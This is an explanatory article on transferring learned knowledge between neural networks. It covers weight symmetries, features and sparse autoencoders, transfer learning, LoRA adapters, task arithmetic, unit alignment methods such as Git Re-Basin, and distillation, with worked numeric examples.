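# Knowledge transfer between neural networks and representations independent of architecture

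## What does it mean to move knowledge from one network to another?

Knowledge transfer between neural networks means taking what one trained network has learned and using it in another. Engineers do it mainly to save money, since a model that reuses part of what an older model learned needs less data and computation. Researchers are also interested because, if something learned in one network also works in a network with a different design, it may be possible to describe what was learned without referring to either network.

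### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed when the network is in use. In the tiny network y = 3 ReLU(2x), the weights are 2 and 3. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so for x = 1 it produces 2. This 2 is an activation, a number the network computes internally for a particular input. For x = 5 the activation is 10, but the weights are still 2 and 3.

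A layer is one stage of a network's calculation. It takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and outputs a new one. A layer of width 512 has 512 units and turns each input into 512 numbers, called activations. These activations are the network's representation of the input at that layer. The network's architecture consists of the kinds of layers it has, their number and widths, and how they connect.

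Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network passes a vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it, so if the vector is (1, 0) and a layer computes (0.5, 2), the next layer receives (1.5, 2). Layers contain attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs), whose hidden units are called "neurons" in the interpretability literature.

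At the end, the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

Researchers often compare the predictions of two networks using the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), which measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. The order of the distributions matters. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(p‖q) is 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is 0.37.

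### Three places to take knowledge from

A network's weights, outputs and activations all reflect what it has learned, and researchers can use any of them to transfer that knowledge to a second network.

Copying weights is the most direct method and the most demanding. The part of the receiving network that takes the copy needs weight matrices of the same shape, and the rest of the network must fit the copied units in their existing order. Distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher's outputs, has far fewer requirements. The student must accept the same inputs and produce outputs in a comparable form, such as probabilities over the same list of tokens, but it can have any internal architecture.

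Activations are somewhere in between. A vector from the tenth layer of one model has its own length and coordinate system, so the receiving network needs a layer that encodes similar information, and usually a translation as well. The translation is often an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector.

### Why copying the numbers fails

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

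f(x) = ReLU(2x) + 3 ReLU(−x)

One unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Swapping the two units, each with its own weights, changes the incoming weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The sum still has the same two terms, so the function is the same for every x.

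The original and the swapped copy both compute f, but averaging their weights gives a network that does not. The averaged incoming weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the averaged outgoing weights are (2, 2), so the network computes 2 ReLU(0.5x) + 2 ReLU(0.5x) = 2 ReLU(x). At x = 1 this gives the correct value, 2, but at x = −1 it gives 0 instead of 3. Copying a single layer also fails. With the original's incoming weights and the swapped copy's outgoing weights, the network computes 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x), which is 6 at x = 1 instead of 2.

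A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and training favours none of them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and other changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. With ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, one can flip the sign of both. Under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. For example, a single unit ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere both when a = 0, b = 0 and when a = 0, b = −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

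Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, measured this damage in two small GPT-2-style language models trained separately on the same collection of books. They moved in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and calculated the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss (prediction error) along the way exceeds a straight line drawn between the two models' losses. The barrier was 4.35 for the raw weights. For comparison, a model that guessed evenly among all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. After they aligned the second model's units and coordinates with the first's, the barrier fell to 0.41, so most of the apparent difference between the models was in how their units and coordinates were arranged.

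Part of that arrangement is a rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate a transformer's entire residual stream without changing a single output. Take any orthogonal matrix Q, that is, a rotation or reflection, for which QQᵀ is the identity. Then adjust the weights as follows:

- the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into their first vectors, becomes W_embd Q
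- every matrix that takes the stream as input becomes Qᵀ W_in
- every matrix whose result goes back into the stream becomes W_out Q, and any output bias turns with it
- the final matrix, which computes the logits, becomes Qᵀ W_head.

The stream x is now xQ, but each block multiplies it by Qᵀ W_in, and xQQᵀ W_in = x W_in, so the rotation cancels before the nonlinear step and is applied again afterwards. The only other operation on the stream is normalisation. RMSNorm, used in many recent models, divides a vector by its length, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which breaks the symmetry, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to fold that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. Because every layer adds to the same stream, the whole network must use the same Q. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses this coupling as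 its starting point.

Rotating the vector (1, 0) by a quarter turn gives (0, 1). Two models with identical behaviour can therefore carry the same information in different coordinates, or a model can spread it over all of its coordinates.

Rotation preserves the distances and angles between activation vectors, but other changes do not. Suppose we add a third unit, ReLU(x + 5), to the small network above and give it an outgoing weight of 0. The network still computes f. Before the addition, the inputs 1 and −1 produced the activation vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Now they produce (2, 0, 6) and (0, 1, 4), whose cosine similarity is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the symmetries in their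 catalogue affect activations only by adding, duplicating and scaling features (or by undoing those steps). Their experiments showed that a comparison of raw activations can mislead in both directions. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarity between inputs, while networks with different functions could have highly correlated ones. They also found conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest weights restores a unique geometry.

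### Features as directions

If single units and coordinates are so arbitrary, we need another way to describe what a network has learned. The usual choice is to describe it in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network encodes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, for example to indicate whether the text is a question or whether it is about dogs. The number depends only on the text, so a feature in this sense can exist whether or not any model encodes it.

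The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how models do this. It holds that a network encodes features as directions in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, in which, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) recalls, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between "king" and "queen". Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector for a text t is a weighted sum,

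h(t) = Σ_i z_i(t) a_i

where z_i(t) is the value of feature i and a_i is its direction. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is also a probe vector b_i whose inner product with h(t) gives back z_i(t), up to a small error.

A feature's direction and the probe that recovers it can be different vectors. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). These directions are not perpendicular, but the probe (1, −1) still recovers "cat" perfectly and the probe (0, 1) recovers "happy", because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

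Two dimensions have room for only two features with perpendicular directions. Language models presumably need to track far more properties of text than they have dimensions. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. For example, three features can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value 1, a probe along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and a ReLU removes this interference. If two features are active at once, however, each of their probes gives 0.5 instead of 1, so superposition works best when few features are active at the same time.

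Garg and colleagues showed that, for m features of which at most k are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to recover every feature, and nearly that many are necessary. The number of storable features can therefore grow exponentially with width. With nonlinear decoding, dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) are enough, so linear accessibility is a stronger requirement than linear representation.

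It is still unsettled how much of the hypothesis is true. Linear probes recover many properties, and adding vectors to activations changes behaviour in predictable ways. But in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that every feature is a direction, though their method relies on many features being directions. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread accept that some features may occupy several dimensions, but argue that this would matter much less than if linearity itself failed.

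### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap in this way, one needs a tool to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Chen and colleagues write its two halves as

encoder: f(x) = σ(x W_e + b_e)

decoder: SAE(x) = f(x) W_d + b_d = Σ_i f_i(x) W_d,i + b_d

Here x is an activation vector with d numbers, f(x) is a list of M feature activations, with M much larger than d, and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The columns of W_e detect features, and the rows of W_d, written W_d,i, are the directions that rebuild x. These columns and rows correspond to the probes and directions of the previous section. Training minimises the squared difference between x and SAE(x). Many versions also minimise a penalty proportional to the sum of the f_i, which pushes most of them to zero. The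 TopK version instead keeps only the k largest.

An SAE with no biases can recover a single active feature when its encoder and decoder both use the three directions in the plane. The encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns the original vector. With two features active, the SAE recovers the right pair, but at half strength.

SAEs were originally developed because neurons seemed to be poor units of description. Anthropic (2023) observed that the neuron is the most natural unit of the computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for such cases. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates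 that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Readable neurons can still be numerous. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold.

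The dispute matters less for transfer than it might seem. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The GPT-2-style models of Theus and colleagues have six layers of 2,048 neurons and a stream of 512 dimensions, so 12,288 vectors share a space in which at most 512 can be at right angles to one another. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, the neurons' contributions would overlap in the stream, and a list of those functions would still describe only one network's parts.

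### What "independent of architecture" could mean

A description of a representation is independent of a change to the network if the change does not alter the description. "Independent of architecture" can refer to at least four kinds of change, some much harder to handle than others.

| Change to the network | What happens to an activation vector h | A description that fails | A description that can survive |
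|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | h becomes Ph, with P a permutation matrix | "Unit 17 responds to dogs" | "Some unit responds to dogs" |
| Rotating or stretching the space | h becomes hA, with A an invertible matrix | Any statement about single units | "Some linear probe recovers whether the text is about dogs" |
| Changing width or depth | h has a different length, or its layer has no exact counterpart | The numbers in a particular probe | The same statement about probes, with the layer left open |
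| Changing the kind of network | There may be no matching layers, units or token positions | Anything that mentions the residual stream | The values of a feature across a set of inputs |

Rotation and stretching are in the same row of the table, but only rotation always preserves angles. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold increases the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 45 to about 84 degrees, although a linear probe can compensate by dividing its second weight by ten. The decision about which of the two changes a description should ignore is partly a matter of choice, and it affects how researchers measure the similarity of two networks. In a transformer with RMSNorm, an arbitrary stretch of the residual stream is not an exact symmetry, so a description that ignores stretching may discard something the network uses.

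A network's width and depth can change without changing the function it computes. For example, one can split a unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, or insert a transformer layer that adds zero to the residual stream. But models of different sizes that were trained separately do not compute quite the same function, so any correspondence between them is approximate.

The last row is the hardest to test. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Because the two models split text into tokens differently, it had to match up stretches of text before comparing activations. Both models are transformers, and a transformer would have even less in common with a network that has no residual stream.

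It is easy to satisfy all four senses. A table of a network's inputs and outputs omits its units, width and kind, but it also omits how the network computes its answers. A feature in the sense of Garg and colleagues is independent of every network by definition. The claim of independence becomes substantial only if networks of different designs can be shown to encode that feature and use it.

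## Which learned weights can be reused in another network?

The simplest way to reuse weights is transfer learning, in which the weights learned on one task become the starting point for another. Suppose a hospital wants to sort X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture" but has only a few thousand labelled images. Its engineers would typically proceed as follows:

1. Pretrain a network on a large dataset, such as photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, or download one that somebody else has pretrained.
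2. Copy some or all of its layers into a new network.
3. Replace the output layer. The old one has 1,000 outputs and the new one needs two, so its weights start out random.
4. Train the new network on the X-rays. The engineers can freeze the copied layers, so that training changes only the new ones, or fine-tune them, so that training changes everything.

Copying works here, unlike in the two-unit example above, because the copied layers all come from one network. Their units still match one another, and the new layers learn to use those units in whatever order they come.

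The choice in step 4 depends mostly on the amount of data. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) explain in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that fine-tuning many weights on few examples can cause overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. Engineers with little data therefore often freeze the copied layers.

### The split-ImageNet experiment

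Networks trained on photographs almost always learn similar filters in their first layer, which detect blobs of colour or edges at particular angles. The last layer has one output per class, so it is specific to its task. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to find out where between these two layers the features stop being general.

They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into two halves, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs each. On each half, they trained an eight-layer convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across an image). For every n from 1 to 7, they then copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained it on B, once with the copied layers frozen and once with them fine-tuned. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers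 copied from network B, so that the task stayed the same.

Copied layers can reduce accuracy even when the task stays the same, so features specific to the old task are not the only cause. The controls relearned task B on top of frozen layers from a network already trained on B. With one or two frozen layers, they matched the ordinary network trained on B, which classified 62.5% of images correctly. They did worse with three to six, especially with four or five. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and that the new upper layers could not rediscover this arrangement while the lower ones stayed fixed. With six or seven frozen layers, there was little left to relearn, and most of the loss disappeared.

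The first two layers of network A transferred to B almost perfectly. Transferring the third layer as well reduced accuracy slightly, and transferring the fourth to seventh reduced it more. Comparison with the control showed that broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers three to five, while specialised features caused most of it at layers six and seven. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points. When Yosinski and colleagues instead split the classes into 551 of man-made things and 449 of natural things, the loss grew to 25 points. Even features transferred between these dissimilar groups were better than random ones, since networks with three or more frozen random layers performed almost at chance.

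Fine-tuning removed both problems. Networks that started with layers from A and kept training them were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained only on B, and 2.1 points more accurate if they had received at least five layers. Longer training does not explain the gain, because the fine-tuned controls trained for just as long without a similar improvement. The experiment used a single architecture and only four random splits (each network took nine and a half days to train), so the exact layer numbers may not apply elsewhere. The control is more useful because it showed that a layer can transfer badly even when its features suit the new task.

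### Pretrained language models and LoRA adapters

Developers of language models now usually keep the entire network. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice, in which developers pretrain a model on a vast amount of text, then train the same weights further on example answers and with reinforcement learning. They don't need to replace the output layer, because the finished model still predicts the next token from the same list. Developers can make many models from one base model. For example, *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares the open model Qwen2.5 with versions that its developers trained further to follow instructions or to work with code or mathematics.

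Fine-tuning every weight of a model with seven billion weights produces another seven billion numbers to store for each task. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by leaving the original weight matrix W0 frozen and training a small change to it:

W = W0 + (α/r) BA

W0 has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 16 or less, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The adapter consists of the pairs of A and B trained for the chosen matrices in the network.

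For an input x, the adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the layer's output. A computes r numbers from the input, and B turns them into a vector in the output space. Both matrices therefore depend on the coordinates of the base model. Suppose A is (1, 0), which picks out the first coordinate, and the base model encodes "this text is about law" as (1, 0). Another model, with a rotated residual stream, may encode it as (0, 1). A would then compute 1 for a legal text in the first model but 0 in the second. If the second model also has a different width, the product Ax is undefined.

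### Growing a larger network

Engineers can reuse weights in a network of a different size if they build the new network from the old one. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) starts with a trained network, builds a wider or deeper one that computes the same function, and then continues training it.

Splitting the one hidden unit of y = 3 ReLU(2x) into two equal copies, as described above, gives

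y = 1.5 ReLU(2x) + 1.5 ReLU(2x)

But training would change the two identical copies in the same way, so the extra unit would add nothing. One remedy is to divide the outgoing weight unequally, for example into 1 and 2. The sum is still 3, but the size of each training step for a unit's incoming weight is proportional to its outgoing weight, so the copies soon differ. To add depth, one can insert a layer that returns its input unchanged. After a ReLU, an identity matrix followed by another ReLU does this, because its inputs are already zero or positive.

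Earlier methods for adding layers changed the network's function, so training first had to repair the damage. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens added depth to Inception, an image classification architecture, and achieved the best ImageNet accuracy at the time. Their method handles changes in width and depth without alignment, but only because the larger network starts with no learned weights of its own.

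### Adding one model's fine-tuning to another

Two models fine-tuned from the same base still have their units in the same order, so it makes sense to add and subtract their weights. Ilharco and colleagues turned this into a method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights,

τ = θ_ft − θ_base

and apply it to a model with the same architecture through θ_new = θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after fine-tuning on French and 0.48 after fine-tuning on law. The two task vectors contain 0.03 and −0.02 at that position, and adding both to the base gives 0.51. Adding several task vectors is meant to produce one model that can do all the tasks, and subtracting one is meant to remove an ability.

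Task arithmetic merges networks by summing their weight changes, but the merged network often performs poorly on some of their tasks. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for merging eight image classifiers fine-tuned from the same network. On average, the merged model retained 63.7% of the separate classifiers' accuracy. It retained 97.5% on photographs of scenes but only 41.2% on those of house numbers.

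Lin and colleagues tried to transfer fine-tuning from one version of a model to another. They subtracted the weights of Llama 3.0 8B, an open model from Meta, from those of its instruction-tuned version, and added the difference, or update, to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They also added the 3.1 update to the 3.0 base. The table shows the accuracy of each combination on MATH, a set of competition problems. Where the base and update come from the same version, the result is Meta's official instruction-tuned model.

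| Base model | No update | Update from Llama 3.0 | Update from Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 17.3% | 28.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |

The result depends far more on the update than on the base model that receives it. Most of the improvement in mathematics from Llama 3.1's fine-tuning also carried over to Llama 3.0. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Llama 3.0's update raised the Llama 3.1 base model's score from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the official model's 80.5%. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and applied the weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct, raising its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. The transfer didn't help with Sinhala, in which the newer model was already better than the fine-tuned older one.

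Lin and colleagues tested how closely related the two base models must be, using five checkpoints from the training of a single model, OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data and exchanged the resulting weight updates between them. The final checkpoint solved 65.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. With the update from the previous checkpoint instead, it solved 77.1%, but with the update from the earliest checkpoint it solved only 19.6%. Transfer can therefore fail even between checkpoints of the same model if much training separates them.

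Lin and colleagues suggest that updates transfer best between models that are close together in weight space, and that stronger models make better use of them. Their experiment cannot fully separate these explanations because the two strongest checkpoints were also close to each other. However, a bad update did little lasting harm. After further fine-tuning, the final checkpoint with the earliest update reached 78.6%, above the 75.5% from ordinary fine-tuning.

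### Aligning networks trained separately

Networks that started from different random weights have their units in different orders, so merging them requires a way to undo the difference. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three methods for finding the right order. One matches units whose activations are similar across the training data. Another, weight matching, needs no data at all. It looks for the reordering π of model B that maximises the inner product of the two models' weights:

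θ_A · π(θ_B)

For the two-unit network and its swapped copy, this product is 2 in the original order and 15 after swapping the units back. Larger networks have too many possible orders to try them all. A ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55,109. Reordering one layer also changes the best order for the next, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the joint problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method probably exists. Their algorithm therefore finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then repeats this for the other layers until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes. The third method searches for the order with the lowest loss after merging. It gives the best results but takes far more computation.

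All three methods removed the loss barrier between small networks trained on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between sufficiently wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Such networks can therefore be very close to reordered versions of each other, judging by the loss between them. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained two networks on differently skewed parts of another dataset and merged them. The merged network had a lower loss on the full data than either original network, but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than a single network trained on all the data.

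On ImageNet, the method reduced the barrier by 67% but did not remove it. It fails for narrow networks, for networks early in training and for some architectures, including ConvNeXt. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks, by means other than ordinary training, that no reordering can connect without a barrier, so the method's success must depend partly on the kind of solution that training tends to find. To merge more than two models, their procedure aligns each model with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad model, and merges the models in pairs instead.

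Units in a transformer's attention blocks cannot be reordered freely, because each block has several heads working in parallel, and moving a unit from one head to another changes the function. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, therefore match whole heads first and then reorder units within each pair. They compare heads by the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in its main directions and do not depend on the order of the units. They also make sure that the two vectors added at each step of the residual stream have their entries in the same order.

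They applied the resulting permutation to task vectors, using two image encoders with the same architecture, CLIP ViT-B/16, but different pretraining data. Without fine-tuning, the target model classified 49.0% of satellite images correctly. Adding the raw task vector reduced this to 41.4%, while adding the reordered one increased it to 54.0%. For house numbers, the raw vector reduced accuracy from 46.0% to 24.0%, while the reordered one increased it to 49.6%. These gains were small, given that the original fine-tuned models had scored above 95% on both tasks. Using ten labelled images per class to set the strength of the update in each layer increased the gains to about 10 percentage points.

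Several groups have tried to move LoRA adapters in the same way, because adapters otherwise become useless when a developer replaces the base model. *LoRA-X* (2025), which works on image generators, restricts an adapter to the directions that the base model's weights already use, so the adapter can strengthen or weaken existing features but not add new ones. An adapter for a "BlueFire" style, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5, still produced that style in another version of the model, whereas an ordinary LoRA adapter did not. ProLoRA, the method in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), also transfers the part of an adapter outside those directions. Both methods rely on strong correlations between the layers of different versions, so they address the easier case of related models.

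*Cross-LoRA* (2025) moves adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma, language models from different companies and with different widths. It finds the main directions of each model's weight matrices, computes the linear map that best aligns them and applies that map to the adapter, without data or training. The paper reports strong transfer among the three families, but without data there is no way to check whether the aligned directions encode the same features.

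### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

Much of this alignment might be unnecessary if networks with the same architecture already used the same few directions in their weights, as Kaushik and colleagues proposed in December 2025. They hypothesized that training moves each layer's weights towards a small subspace that depends on the architecture but hardly at all on the task, the data or the random starting weights.

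To find a subspace shared by many models, researchers stack the rows of the models' matching weight matrices and subtract the average row. They then calculate the directions along which the rows vary most. If the rows were (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−3, −6), the single direction (1, 2) would describe all of them, with coefficients 1, 2 and −3. In real models the fit is only approximate, so researchers test whether a network still works when they replace its weights with their projections onto a few shared directions.

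In many cases, networks with the same architecture share a small set of weight directions that can be reused for other tasks. Kaushik and colleagues analysed 500 LoRA adapters, each trained on a different task for the language model Mistral-7B, and found that 16 or fewer directions per layer captured most of the variation. They then reconstructed adapters for nine tasks that they had left out when calculating the directions. With directions from 450 other adapters, the reconstructions scored 72.3 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 73.7 for the original adapters. With directions from only 50 adapters, they scored 55.8. The same approach was applied to about 500 vision transformers. Models outside that collection had 87.8% accuracy when their weights were restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace, compared with 91.3% with their original weights. The subspace also made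 it possible to learn new tasks by training 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. This reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1% on CIFAR-100, but by almost nine points on a dataset of flowers.

These results are good evidence that related models can share a compact description, but much weaker evidence that unrelated networks come to share one through training. All 500 Mistral adapters modify the same base model and use its coordinates, and the LLaMA and Flan-T5 models in the study are also fine-tuned versions. Kaushik and colleagues took the vision transformers from a public repository without filtering them, so many of those may be related too.

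Their main test of independent networks used nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets. With directions calculated from the other networks, average accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. However, the shared directions in this test describe only individual filters. A 3 × 3 filter has nine numbers, so its subspace can have at most nine dimensions, and a 1 × 1 filter is a single number, so it can't be compressed. Each network also keeps its own coefficients for its filters, and these determine how its units connect. The test therefore suggests that the filters of separately trained networks are made from similar small patterns, which could be true even if the networks' units are in completely different orders.

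Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They analyse one architecture at a time because they know of no way to compare such subspaces across architectures, and they present their theorems as motivation, not as a proof that the subspaces are universal. They also note that many pairs of matrices A and B give the same LoRA update, so their separate analyses of A and B may partly reflect how training happened to divide the update between them. *Position* (2026), which argues for generating network weights directly, calls the evidence for shared subspaces "still preliminary".

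### A shared ancestor or a computed alignment

Weight reuse owes much of its success to common ancestry, since ordinary fine-tuning barely changes a base model's coordinates. *CERSA* (2026) compared the main directions of the attention weights in a large vision transformer before and after fine-tuning and found more than 99.5% similarity on every task. In the Qwen2.5 family, *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the weights of the base model and its instruction-following version. For the code and mathematics versions, which were trained much further, the similarity was only 0.52 to 0.75. These numbers do not measure whether an update would transfer, but together with the OLMo experiment they suggest that the benefit of a shared ancestor fades as training continues.

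Two networks without a sufficiently close common ancestor need an alignment before weights from one can be useful in the other. The alignment can be a reordering of units if the networks have the same layout. Networks of different widths have no one-to-one reordering, so they need an approximate map between directions, as in Cross-LoRA.

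## How does a student network learn from a teacher's outputs?

In distillation, the student network learns from the outputs that the teacher produces for a set of inputs. It never receives the teacher's weights, so the units of the two networks don't need to be aligned.

The method began as a way to shrink ensembles, which are groups of models that make a joint prediction. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, but running all of them is slow. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models intended for devices with little computing power, such as hearing aids. They ran unlabelled data through the ensemble and trained a small network on the resulting scores. The small networks usually showed no significant loss in performance, and some with a thousandth as many weights as the ensemble were often just as accurate.

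Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea into a more general method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They suspected that researchers had neglected the idea because they equated a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a model could change form and keep its knowledge. They proposed a more abstract view, in which the knowledge is the learned mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever network computes it.

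### The distillation loss

A label for a photograph of a cat says only that "cat" is right and everything else is wrong. A teacher's output contains more information. Suppose its logits for cat, fox and car are 4, 2 and 0. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the image looks more like a fox than a car. But both probabilities are small and have little effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

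p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 4, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order is the same, but the two wrong answers together now have about half of the total probability.

During training, the student's logits are divided by the same temperature. Afterwards the student runs at T = 1. If the correct labels are known, the loss combines both sources:

L = α T² H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − α) H(y, q(1))

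Here p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i is the cross-entropy, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The constant α sets the relative weight of the teacher's outputs and the labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the labels had much less weight than the teacher's outputs.

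The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. The gradient, which determines how strongly training adjusts the student's logit for class i, is (q_i − p_i)/T. A high temperature also brings q_i and p_i closer together, so the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T².

Suppose the student's logits for cat, fox and car are 4, 0 and 2, so it mistakenly ranks car above fox. It still gives "cat" the same probability as the teacher does, 0.87, so the mistake doesn't change the value of the label term. The teacher term does penalize the mistake. At T = 1, it pushes the fox logit upwards with a strength of 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. At T = 4, the strength is 16 × (0.31 − 0.19)/4 = 0.48, nearly five times as much.

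At very high temperatures, the method becomes equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits, after subtracting each network's average logit. The student is then also trained to match the most negative logits, which may be noisy because the teacher's training hardly constrained them. In experiments on handwritten digits, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units per layer. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. Hinton and colleagues concluded that ignoring the very negative logits can help a student that is too small to learn everything.

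### What the wrong answers teach

A teacher shown a photograph of a BMW may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability will still be many times higher than the one it assigns to "carrot". These ratios reflect how the teacher generalises. They can also differ between examples of the same class, since one handwritten 2 may resemble a 3 and another a 7.

To measure how much a student can learn from a teacher's outputs, Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher with two layers of 1,200 units on 60,000 images of digits, shifting the images by up to two pixels in each direction. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained on the labels alone, made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the teacher's outputs at temperature T = 20, it made 74. The student never saw a shifted image, so it must have gained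 some of the benefit of the shifts from the teacher's probabilities.

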